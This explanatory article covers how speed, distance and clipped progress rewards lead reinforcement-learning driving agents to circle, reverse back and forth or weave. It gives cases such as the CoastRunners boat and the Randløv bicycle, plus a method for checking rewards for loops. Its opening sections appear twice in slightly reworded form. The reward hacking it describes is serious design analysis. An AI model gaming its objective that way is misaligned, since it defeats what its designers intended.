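# Circling, back-and-forth driving and weaving caused by speed and progress rewards in driving agents

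## How speed and progress rewards work, and why a loop can pay

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behavior to increase the total. In automated driving the agent controls a real or simulated car, and a designer writes the reward as a formula based on things like speed, lane position and collisions. If the formula rewards motion, the behavior with the highest total can be one the designer did not want. A car that drives in circles, or back and forth over the same stretch, may receive more reward than a car that goes where it should. In a milder form of the problem, the car reaches its destination but swerves from side to side on the way.

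### The parts of the learning problem

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of real road. The agent observed the state, meaning the situation the car was in, through one forward-facing camera, the current speed and the steering angle. Each action was a steering angle together with a target speed. The policy, which is the rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes, was a small neural network. The reward was forward speed. Each episode, or training drive, ended when the car left the lane and the safety driver took over.

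The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Speed summed over time is distance, so an agent rewarded for speed learns to drive as far as it can before the safety driver steps in. This suits lane following, because the task has no destination and a car that turns in a circle leaves its lane at once. The same reward is risky when the car has to reach a destination.

Most systems also apply a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its face value. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9, which made a reward ten steps away count for about a third. Their discount factor is low for the field. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues documented the set-ups of ten published driving systems, largely by writing to their authors. Eight used 0.99, though for one of these the first author only suspected so.

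An arrival or a crash is a terminal state, which means the task is over and no further reward can follow. A time limit cuts the episode off even though the car could have driven on and earned more. Knox and colleagues suspect that most time limits in driving papers exist to make training feasible and are not part of the task. Kendall and colleagues also cut episodes off when another driver wanted to use their road. They then restored the network to its state before that drive, so that the agent did not learn from the interruption as if it were a driving error.

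### Payment for speed, for distance and for getting closer

A single reward on arrival is the obvious choice, and it can work when the trip is short. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2018), whose system is among the ten that Knox and colleagues documented, trained an agent to cross an intersection with +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step, in episodes of at most 20 or 60 seconds. On a longer drive, an untrained agent steering more or less at random will almost never arrive, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Even if it arrives, a single reward after several minutes makes it hard to tell which of thousands of actions helped. Rewarding lap times in racing has the same problem. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) therefore rewards the agent at every step for distance along the track's centreline, with a large bonus for a completed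 lap.

Payments along the way come in roughly three kinds.

- **Speed.** The agent earns more per step the faster it drives. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) the efficiency term is the car's speed divided by the speed limit, times a weight. Nothing in that term depends on where the car is heading.
- **Distance driven.** The agent earns a fixed amount per metre of path, whatever the direction. Since speed times the length of a step is the distance covered in that step, this is the speed payment in other units, at least while the speed payment stays proportional to speed.
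- **Waypoints or movement towards the goal.** The agent earns something for getting closer, either continuously or in lumps. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite one system that pays at 40% and again at 60% of the way.

Published reward functions often combine speed and progress. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards progress along the lane's centreline and speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, penalises straying from the middle of the lane, and adds a final bonus or penalty. A reward that suits a racetrack may not suit a city trip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes racing rewards, which put progress and lap time first, from urban navigation, which requires the car to complete its route.

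### Distance driven and net progress

Distance driven is the length of the car's path. Net progress is how much closer the car has got to its destination, measured along the route. A car that goes 300 metres up the road, turns round and comes back has driven 600 metres and made no net progress. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a major problem with the usual speed and distance rewards, because an agent can move directly away from its goal and still receive them.

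A little algebra makes the difference plain. Let dₜ be the route length still remaining after step t. If the reward for each step is dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, the agent earns when it gets closer and pays when it falls back. Over a whole episode of T steps the intermediate terms cancel, and the undiscounted sum is d₀ − d_T, the remaining distance at the start minus the remaining distance at the end. No detour can push that sum above d₀. Knox and colleagues consider a version of this attribute scaled by the full route length, so that a successful trip always adds up to exactly 1. (The two terms in their printed formula are the wrong way round, but the stated total settles which sign they meant.)

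The cancellation depends on a negative reward for lost ground. Designers sometimes remove it, perhaps because penalising a necessary detour seems unfair, and use a clipped progress bonus, max(0, dₜ₋₁ − dₜ), instead. A car that drives forward ten metres and reverses ten metres then receives ten metres' worth of reward each time it repeats the cycle. Clipping can be easy to miss in a written description. In its centreline term, *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* multiplies the car's advance by a factor that marks the correct driving direction. The car is penalised for lost ground only if that factor stays above zero when it goes the wrong way, so judging a reward of this form requires checking the code.

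### Why arrival can lose to a loop

A loop is any sequence of moves that returns the car to the state it started from. When an agent is rewarded for speed or distance driven, nothing caps the total reward it can collect on one route. On a one-kilometre route, it can be rewarded for a thousand metres of driving, or for ten thousand if it keeps going round the block. Arrival is a terminal state, so the agent receives no further reward after reaching the destination.

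Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. If a loop brings a net gain in reward each time round and there is no discounting, an agent that repeats it forever has an infinite return, while any path that reaches the goal has a finite one. The best policy therefore never reaches the goal, however large the arrival bonus is.

Discounting makes the loop's return finite, but it can still be large. With an average reward of r per step, looping forever yields a return of r/(1 − γ), which is 50 when r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. Suppose another car earns the same 0.5 per step on its way to the destination and then receives a bonus. Both cars earn the same amount until the second one arrives, so reaching the destination yields a higher return only if the bonus exceeds what the looping car has yet to earn, which is about 50. This threshold doesn't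 depend on how far away the destination is.

Knox and Stone also saw the effect in experiments with mountain car, a standard small simulation in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. The reward came from models of how 19 human trainers had rewarded an earlier agent by pressing keys. Without discounting (γ = 1), all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99 eighteen of them did. Knox and Stone watched agents from five of the models at γ = 1 and found each one going through a circuit. The problem appeared even though episodes stopped after 400 steps, which kept every return finite. The trainers had taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, which may have affected how they pressed the keys. The experiment is decent evidence for the mechanism, but I would not use it to estimate driving failure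 rates.

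## How speed and progress rewards work, and why a loop can pay

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behavior to increase the total. In automated driving, the agent controls a real or simulated car, and a designer writes the reward as a formula based on things like speed, lane position and collisions. If the formula rewards motion, a car that drives in circles, or back and forth over the same stretch, may receive more total reward than one that goes where it should. In a milder case, the car gets there but swerves from side to side on the way.

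### The parts of the learning problem

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of real road. The agent observed the state, meaning the car's situation, through one forward-facing camera, the current speed and the steering angle. Each action was a steering angle together with a target speed. The policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, was a small neural network. The reward was forward speed. Each episode, or training drive, ended when the car left the lane and the safety driver took over.

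The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Speed summed over time is distance, so this reward trains the agent to drive as far as it can before the safety driver steps in. This is sensible for lane following, because the task has no destination and a car that circles leaves its lane at once. The same reward becomes risky when the car has to reach a destination.

Most systems also apply a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of future rewards. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a third of its full value. A discount factor of 0.9 is low for the field. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) documented the set-ups of ten published driving systems, largely by writing to their authors. Eight used 0.99, though for one of those eight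 the first author only suspected so.

An arrival or a crash is a terminal state, meaning the task is over and no further reward can follow. A time limit cuts the episode off even though the car could have driven on and earned more. Knox and colleagues suspect that most time limits in driving papers exist to make training feasible and are not part of the task itself. When another driver wanted to use their road, an interruption unrelated to the car's driving, Kendall and colleagues stopped the episode and restored the model to its state before that drive.

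### Payment for speed, for distance and for getting closer

The obvious way to reward a trip is to give the agent a single reward on arrival. A similar scheme can work for short trips. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2018), whose system is among the ten that Knox and colleagues documented, trained an agent to cross an intersection with +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step, in episodes of at most 20 or 60 seconds. On a longer drive, an untrained agent that steers almost at random will almost never arrive, so it has nothing to learn from. Even if it does arrive, it can't easily tell which of the thousands of actions it took over several minutes earned the reward. Rewarding lap times in racing has the same problem. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) therefore mainly rewards the agent at every step for distance along the track's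 centreline, with a large bonus for a completed lap.

Payments along the way come in roughly three kinds:

- Speed. The agent earns more per step the faster it drives. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) the efficiency term is the car's speed divided by the speed limit, times a weight. Nothing in that term depends on where the car is heading.
- Distance driven. The agent earns a fixed amount per metre of path, whatever the direction. Since speed times the length of a step is the distance covered in that step, this is the speed payment in other units, as long as the speed payment stays proportional to speed.
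- Waypoints, or movement towards the goal. The agent earns something for getting closer, either continuously or in lumps. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite one system that pays at 40% and again at 60% of the way.

Published rewards often combine speed and progress terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a reward for progress along the lane's centreline, a reward for speed (as a fraction of 80 km/h), a penalty for straying from the middle of the lane, and a final bonus or penalty. A reward that suits racing may not suit city driving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes roughly the right distinction between racing rewards, which put progress and lap time first, and urban navigation, which requires the car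 to complete its route.

### Distance driven and net progress

Distance driven is the length of the car's path. Net progress is how much closer the car has come to its destination, measured along the route. A car that goes 300 metres up the road, turns round and comes back has driven 600 metres and made no net progress. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a major problem with the usual speed and distance rewards, because an agent can move directly away from its goal and still receive them.

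A little algebra makes the difference plain. Let dₜ be the route length still remaining after step t. If the reward for each step is dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, the agent earns when the car gets closer and pays when it falls back. Over an episode of T steps the intermediate terms cancel, and the undiscounted sum is d₀ − d_T: the remaining distance at the start minus the remaining distance at the end. No detour can push that sum above d₀. Knox and colleagues consider a version scaled by the full route length, so that a successful trip always adds up to exactly 1. (The two terms in their printed formula are the wrong way round, but the stated total settles which sign they meant.)

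The cancellation depends on subtracting reward for lost ground. A clipped progress bonus, max(0, dₜ₋₁ − dₜ), removes that penalty. A car that drives forward ten metres and reverses ten metres then gains ten metres' worth of reward per cycle, and can repeat the cycle until the episode ends. The centreline term in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* multiplies the advance by a factor that marks the correct driving direction. If that factor falls to zero whenever the car moves backwards, reversing carries no penalty; if it only checks which lane the car is in, reversing may still reduce the reward. The difference is easy to miss in the written formula, so judging a reward of this form requires reading the code.

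### Why arrival can lose to a loop

A loop is any sequence of moves that returns the car to the state it started from. Rewards for speed or distance driven have no limit on the total a car can collect on one route. On a one-kilometre route, the car can be rewarded for one kilometre of driving, or for ten if it keeps going round the block, and the rewards stop when it arrives.

If each lap of a loop brings a net gain and rewards are not discounted, an agent that repeats the loop forever earns an infinite return, while any path that reaches the goal earns a finite one. The best policy therefore never reaches the goal, however large the bonus for arriving. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

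Discounting makes the loop's return finite, but the return can still be large. With an average reward r per step, endless looping is worth r/(1 − γ), which is 50 when r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. Suppose another car earns the same 0.5 per step on its way to the destination and then receives a bonus. Both cars earn equally until the moment of arrival, when the looping car's future rewards are still worth about 50, so the bonus has to exceed that amount for arriving to give the higher return. The distance to the destination doesn't affect this threshold.

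Knox and Stone also saw the effect in an experiment with mountain car, a standard small simulation in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The reward came from models of how 19 human trainers had rewarded an earlier agent. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance without discounting, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone watched undiscounted agents from five of the models, and each was going round in some circuit. The problem appeared even though every episode stopped after 400 steps, which kept returns finite. The trainers had taught an agent that looked only at immediate reward, which may have affected their feedback. The experiment is decent evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show much about how often it would affect a driving agent.

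A published driving reward shows the same incentive. According to Knox and colleagues, the urban driving system of Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) rewarded speed, with a peak at 5 metres per second, and penalized each step, steering, collisions and leaving the lane. It gave no reward for arrival, which ended the episode. At a steady speed, a car that arrives after 25 seconds collects half the undiscounted reward it could get by driving until the 50-second limit. A termination rule prevents circling, because the episode also ends when the car's centre is more than two metres from the route, and no ordinary car can turn a full circle in that space. A designer who copies the reward but relaxes this rule makes circling possible.

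### Circling, driving back and forth, and weaving

An agent can collect reward by circling or driving back and forth instead of completing its trip. Circling is the natural way to exploit a reward for speed or distance, since a car can hold its speed through a steady turn. It also works when a waypoint gives its reward again on every pass. Driving back and forth mainly exploits the clipped progress bonus, but it also earns a speed reward that ignores whether the car is moving forward or backward.

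An agent can learn to drive in circles even when circling earns no reward. *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's notes on a small robot car, describes an agent that received a penalty for hitting obstacles and zero for everything else. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which avoided the penalty. The builder then added a penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight. This is one robot in one flat, but whenever the reward gives an agent no reason to go anywhere, a loop can score as well as the best policy.

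Weaving is repeated side-to-side steering while the car still advances, and it gains much less reward than circling or driving back and forth. A car that always points 20 degrees to the left or right of the road's direction drives about 6% farther than the length of the road, so a reward per metre driven gives it 6% more over the same route. It earns no more per second, because the car is no faster. If the reward is for progress along the route, weaving slightly reduces it, because part of the car's speed goes sideways. When a car with such a reward weaves anyway, the cause may lie outside the progress term. For example, Kendall and colleagues found in simulation that choosing among a few fixed actions gave jerkier driving than continuous steering did. Some designers penalise large steering angles or counter-steering, but Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose rewards leave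 out comfort.

### Shaping and reward hacking

Most of these rewards are attempts at reward shaping, in which the designer adds reward to guide learning, on top of the reward that measures the result. The agent receives only the sum, so it cannot distinguish the two. Knox and colleagues state the usual advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and found that driving researchers mostly ignore it. Of the 19 publications they reviewed, 13 clearly contained shaping. They examined eight of those closely, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it might change which policy is best.

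In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the change in some potential, a number assigned to each state, from one state to the next. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards without that form. Researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming when an agent collects a high reward without producing the result its designer wanted. Knox and colleagues dislike both terms because they put the blame on an agent that has correctly optimised a flawed formula. Their objection is fair, and the formula is the right place to look for the fault.

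It is harder to say how often this happens in driving research. The best-known loops come from a simulated bicycle and a boat in a racing game. Knox and colleagues saw no "blatantly catastrophic" loopholes in the driving literature, and they suggest that trial-and-error tuning explains this. All eight groups that described their design process to them had tuned the reward this way, so a circling car would have prompted a correction long before publication. Rules that end an episode early probably help too. Of the ten systems they documented, one ends the episode when the car stops progressing or turns the wrong way, and another when it strays too far from the planned path. The absence of circling cars in published papers is therefore weak evidence that the rewards themselves are sound.

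## Where the behaviour has been observed

The clearest recorded cases of looping come from a simulated bicycle, a video game and an indoor navigation simulator. A few more come from small robots, though some of these are only anecdotes. None of the cases involves a full-size car on a road, and none dates from 2025 or 2026.

### A bicycle that circled its starting point

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Randløv (1998) described the balancing half in a magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent observed how far the bicycle was leaning, how the lean was changing, and the angle and movement of the handlebars, then chose how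 hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. On average it fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds, and in one run the longest of the first 151 rides covered seven metres.

In their first experiments on riding a bicycle to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so the progress bonus was clipped at zero. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. They explained that the reward function rewarded circling and that riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is physically very stable.

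Most retellings understate the second reason. Suppose the reward was proportional to the metres gained. A circle of radius R around the start brings the bicycle 2R metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap and takes it 2R metres away on the other half, without penalty. The lap is 2πR metres long, so circling earns 1/π, or about 32%, of what a straight ride earns per metre. A circling agent would have to ride about 3.1 kilometres to match the progress reward from one direct trip, and would then pull ahead because it could keep circling. Until that point, riding straight would earn more, but an agent that keeps falling over can't do it. A car doesn't fall over, so the case is good evidence that a clipped bonus permits circling and weaker evidence that a car would learn to circle as readily.

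The bicycle agent stayed about 950 metres short of the goal because of a fault in the progress term of its reward. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of agents that met the letter of their objective but missed its purpose, incorrectly describes the bicycle as circling the goal. This error could mislead a designer into looking for the fault in the arrival reward.

### A boat that kept hitting the same targets

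CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained with that score as its reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still 20 percent higher on average than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course in the normal way.

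The targets were like waypoints that give their reward again on every visit. The score did not reward forward movement or penalise crashes, so nothing in it discouraged circling. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and OpenAI had included the game in an internal racing benchmark on that basis. A driving team that adopts a simulator's built-in score also risks rewarding behaviour it did not intend.

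The 20 percent figure reflects how many points the lagoon offered. It doesn't show that the agent raced better than people, who presumably were mostly trying to finish. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's episodes might have prevented the circling. This is plausible, since anyone watching would have objected, but they offered it only as a possibility.

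### A navigator that kept re-entering the goal area

A more recent loop is subtler, and it deserves more attention from anyone designing a driving reward. *OVRL-V2* (2023) concerns image-goal navigation, in which a simulated agent receives a picture of a place and has to find its way there and stop. The paper examines a reward from earlier work, called ZER, which had improved performance on the task. Four parts matter:

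- a bonus for stopping within a set radius of the goal, and a further bonus for stopping there while facing it;
- the signed distance term dₜ₋₁ − dₜ;
- an angle term, θₜ₋₁ − θₜ, which rewards turning towards the goal but applies only inside the radius;
- a small charge for every step.

The distance term cancels over any loop, as the previous section showed, and the angle term would too if it applied everywhere. Because it applies only inside the radius, the agent can let its angle get worse outside without penalty and then earn reward for improving it inside. A trajectory plotted in *OVRL-V2* shows the agent doing this near the goal, repeatedly entering and leaving the radius. The paper attributes the behaviour to the angle term, which is not a difference of potentials.

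For a car, the equivalent would be a bonus for lining up with a parking bay or exit lane that applies only within a few metres of it. A designer could confirm that the progress term is symmetrical and still have created a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly by driving in a loop. The reward in the reported case had also produced good test results, so such results may not reveal the problem.

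### Small robots and second-hand reports

The closest case to back-and-forth driving on real hardware is a Lego robot that Peter Vamplew described in a 2004 paper. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on a marked path. Vamplew expected it to follow the path round its curves, but it learned to alternate left and right turns, which moved it slowly backwards. It could then cover the first straight section repeatedly without reaching a bend. The loop came from combining two turns that looked harmless on their own, so removing reverse from a car's actions doesn't guarantee that the car can't go backwards. The robot's sensors were too limited for a reward based on position, so the fix was an extra reward for choosing the forward action.

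The other reports are weaker evidence. The account of the hobbyist's robot car in the previous section, which circled in a flat with no reward for going anywhere, is first-hand but doesn't describe a controlled experiment. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a tweet from someone who connected a neural network to a Roomba vacuum cleaner, rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. It didn't circle, but its reward, like many driving rewards, measured speed and ignored direction. The list also describes a simulated running creature that spun when rewarded for forward velocity. It exploited a numerical overflow, so the simulator was partly at fault.

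Robotaxis that circle are a separate matter, since a sighting alone doesn't reveal whether a trained reward caused the behaviour.

### Driving agents that had no room to circle

Plenty of driving agents have trained on speed or distance without any report of circling. Their set-ups go a long way towards explaining this.

*MicroRacer* (2022), a small racing simulator for teaching, uses speed as the only positive reward. Its designers limited what the agent can observe to discourage users from adding ad hoc reward terms, which they argue can bias an agent towards inferior strategies. The argument is reasonable for a race, but a speed reward ignores direction. The simulator adds a penalty when a run ends because the car is too slow or has left the track. A car circling fast inside the borders would avoid this penalty, so circling is prevented only if the track is too narrow to turn in.

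*Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning* (2020) used a more careful formula in the racing simulator TORCS. The reward at each step was 0.0002v(cos β + |α|), where v is speed in km/h, β is the angle between the car and the road, and α measures how well centred the car is in its lane. The cosine is negative when the car faces the wrong way, and it averages zero over a full circle at steady speed. But the |α| term is never negative, so the formula on its own would still give a circling car some reward. Episodes ended when the car left its lane, which left very little room to circle, or after 1,200 steps (120 seconds).

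The racing car in *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* has more protection against these behaviours. Its reward is the signed change in position along the centreline, and an episode ends early, with a penalty, if the car leaves the track, is damaged or makes too little progress. In Kendall and colleagues' work on a real road, the safety driver provided this protection.

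On a closed circuit, the task is to drive round and there is no destination. Racing results can show whether an agent spins on the spot or turns back, but not whether it would keep collecting reward instead of driving to a destination. A city map with side streets and roundabouts has far more loops than any of these set-ups did.

### Rare, or removed before publication?

The survey by Knox and colleagues is the best evidence on published driving research. They describe the agent that circles to collect progress reward as a common loophole in reinforcement learning, but they found nothing so blatant in the 19 driving publications they reviewed, most of which used reward shaping. Their sample was every paper they could find on the subject at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected automated driving venues. Papers in such venues report systems that work, so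 they would be unlikely to include a car that only circled.

Knox and colleagues' own explanation, which they offer only as a "perhaps", is trial-and-error tuning. The eight groups that described their process each started from a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms until they were satisfied with the trained agent. In Knox and colleagues' summary, these accounts concern tuning in general, not fixes for cars that circled.

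Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles in their first experiments, and readers know this only because the two chose to mention an early failure. A hobbyist likewise changed his reward after watching his robot circle. Driving papers seldom go into such detail. Of the ten that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its final reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. Papers that omit part of the final design are unlikely to describe discarded versions.

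But tuning doesn't catch every fault in a reward. It missed a loop in the navigation reward in *OVRL-V2*, and it misses milder faults in driving rewards. Jaritz and colleagues, whose work is in the survey, trained agents in a racing video game with a reward for staying near the middle of the track. They reported that the cars did not take the best racing lines, partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center". Knox and colleagues count this as a learned loophole. Of the eight papers with shaping that they examined closely, the Jaritz paper was the only one to discuss an undesirable effect of its shaping. Only three of the eight reported the return their agents achieved, and without that figure a reader can't easily tell whether bad driving came from the reward or from incomplete learning. Tuning also doesn't ensure that the underlying formula is sound. Seven of the nine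 rewards that Knox and colleagues could check scored a drive that crashes halfway above leaving the car parked.

The other reading is that circling is rare in driving. This is probably true for a car confined to a lane, with a short time limit and a rule against leaving the route, because it has few loops to find. Circling may not stay rare without those limits. Lists of failures can't show how often it happens. DeepMind (2020) called specification gaming common and had collected around 60 examples across all kinds of task, but nobody counted the agents that were trained without trouble. The cases above have the same bias, because people write up a bicycle that circles and not one that rides to its goal.

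On balance, reward tuning and confined tasks together explain the scarcity of reported loops better than any natural resistance to looping in driving agents. A new, untuned reward on an open road network has neither protection. Borrowing a published formula gives only limited protection, because it was tuned for one learning algorithm and one set of conditions. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents they watched while tuning. If so, a loop that takes a long time to discover could appear only after tuning has ended.

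## Checking a reward for loops before training

A designer can find many profitable loops with a map, the reward formula and a calculator, before training anything. The check has four steps:

1. List the loops the car can physically drive.
2. Add up the reward for one round of each loop.
3. Divide by the time one round takes. This gives the loop's rate, in reward per second.
4. Multiply the best rate by the time limit, and compare the result with the return from finishing the route.

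Dividing a loop's reward by its duration matters because a long loop can give more reward per round than a short one but less per second. In a task with finitely many states and no randomness, an agent with a fixed policy must eventually return to a state it has already visited and then repeat the same cycle. Its long-run average reward is therefore the average over that cycle. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds on this fact. When some moves take longer than others, the equivalent measure is the cycle's total reward divided by its total time, which *Graph-Based Minimum Dwell Time and Average Dwell Time Computations* (2014) calls the profit-to-time ratio.

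The list can be fairly short because it needs only simple loops, which pass through no state twice. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if any loop has the best possible average reward, some simple loop has it too. For example, a figure of eight is two circles joined, and its average reward can't be higher than that of the better circle. Traffic and sensor noise make real driving less predictable, so the theory is only a rough guide on a busy road.

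### Loops a car can drive

The sideways acceleration a car can sustain limits how fast it can circle. At speed v on a radius R, that acceleration is v²/R. If the limit is 4 m/s², which is a hard corner for a passenger but well within the grip of dry tyres, a car on a 5-metre radius can manage about 4.5 m/s. Circling at 8 m/s takes a radius of at least 16 metres, so the car would need a roundabout, a car park or a very large junction. The check should use the simulator's limits, because the agent trains on the simulator's physics and a crude simulator may allow much tighter turns.

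The table gives rates for two rewards, each worth 1 per metre. One is for distance driven, and the other is a clipped bonus for progress, measured straight along the direction of the road.

| Loop | One round | Distance reward per second | Clipped bonus per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight circle, 5 m radius, 4.5 m/s | 31 m in 7 s | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Roundabout, 16 m radius, 8 m/s | 101 m in 12.6 s | 8 | 2.5 |
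| Square block, 100 m sides, 8 m/s | 400 m in 50 s | 8 | 2 |
| 5 m forward and 5 m in reverse, 2 m/s | 10 m in 5 s | 2 | 1 |

These figures ignore slowing for corners and changing gear, so they err on the high side.

The rate at which a car can collect a waypoint's reward depends on how quickly it can cross the waypoint again. Suppose waypoints are 100 metres apart and each gives a reward of 50. A 1,000-metre route then gives 500, but a car that turns round and recrosses one waypoint every 20 seconds collects 750 in 300 seconds. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with a reward of 10 for the goal, 100 for every visit to a waypoint, and a discount factor γ = 0.9. Staying at the waypoint is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the best policy never moves on to the goal. The paper's favourable results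 for waypoints all assume that the agent can reach each one only once per episode.

Standing still belongs on the list too, since it returns the car to the same state at every step. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained agents in the driving simulator CARLA using the reward from Roach, an earlier driving system. This reward is given at every step for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full reward. Red phases in CARLA are long and green ones short, and some agents learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the agents eventually stopped doing this, but the finished agents still slowed down when approaching green lights.

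Jaeger and colleagues replaced that reward with one based on the percentage of the route completed, which limits the total to 100 per episode. This suggests a quick screening test. Designers can check whether each term in a driving reward has a maximum total that stays the same however long the episode lasts. Any term whose maximum grows with the time limit needs a loop check. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid robot climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, calculates such a maximum for each progress term in its main reward, and none depends on episode length.

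### Sizing an arrival bonus

With a reward of 1 per metre driven, a 1,000-metre route and a 300-second limit, a car that drives the route at 10 m/s arrives after 100 seconds with a total reward of 1,000. A car that circles at 8 m/s until the limit collects 2,400. Arriving gives the higher total only with a bonus of more than 1,400.

Discounting changes the figures a lot. With γ = 0.99 per second, a steady reward of r per second for n seconds is worth r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). Finishing is then worth about 634 and circling about 761, a gap of 127. The bonus comes after 100 seconds, so it is discounted to 0.366 of its value. To make finishing worth more than circling, the bonus has to exceed 127/0.366, or about 346.

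Both thresholds assume that the car circles from the start, but it could do better by driving the route at full speed and then circling just short of the destination. It would then have 200 seconds left, worth 1,600 without discounting and about 693 with it. A designer should use these larger numbers.

| Time limit | γ per second | Bonus to beat circling from the start | Bonus to beat circling just short of the destination |
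|---|---|---|---|
| 150 s | 1 | 200 | 400 |
| 300 s | 1 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| 600 s | 1 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| 300 s | 0.99 | 346 | 693 |
| 600 s | 0.99 | 448 | 795 |
| 300 s | 0.999 | 1,240 | 1,451 |

Without discounting, a bonus of 1,700 passes the check at 300 seconds but is far too small at 600 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 750 passes at 300 seconds, but it is about half the size needed with γ = 0.999.

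According to Knox and colleagues, three of the ten systems they documented set the time limit to however long the route would take at 10 km/h. Under that rule, a 1-kilometre route allows 360 seconds, and the bonus for finishing must exceed 1,880 for a car to earn more by finishing than by circling at 8 m/s from the start. On a 2-kilometre route, the bonus must exceed 3,760. A fixed bonus chosen for the short routes in a training set would therefore be too small for the long ones.

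The length of a step also matters, because γ applies once per step. The systems that used a γ of 0.99 had steps ranging from a few hundredths of a second to 2 seconds. At that γ, endless circling at 8 m/s is worth 80 with steps of 0.1 seconds and 1,600 with steps of 2 seconds, so a reward copied from a paper is incomplete without its step length.

The check also depends on how the learning algorithm treats the time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends that, when a policy should carry on beyond the limit, the algorithm add an estimate of the future reward that the time-out cut off. The agent then learns as if the drive had no limit, so the designer should leave the limit out of the sum, which makes circling worth 800 at γ = 0.99 per second. Without discounting, the designer faces the positive circuits problem again.

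### Arriving late

A bonus large enough to make the car arrive may not make it arrive promptly. Without discounting, a car can circle for 200 seconds, drive the route in the last 100, and collect 2,600 plus the bonus. The direct trip earns 1,000 plus the same bonus, so increasing the bonus doesn't change the difference of 1,600. An agent has to know how much time is left to collect all of that difference, but many agents could collect part of it by driving a lap or two on the way.

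With discounting, the bonus is worth less the later the agent arrives. At γ = 0.99 per second, circling forever at 8 m/s is worth 800, so an agent about to arrive does better by finishing than by circling if the bonus exceeds 800.

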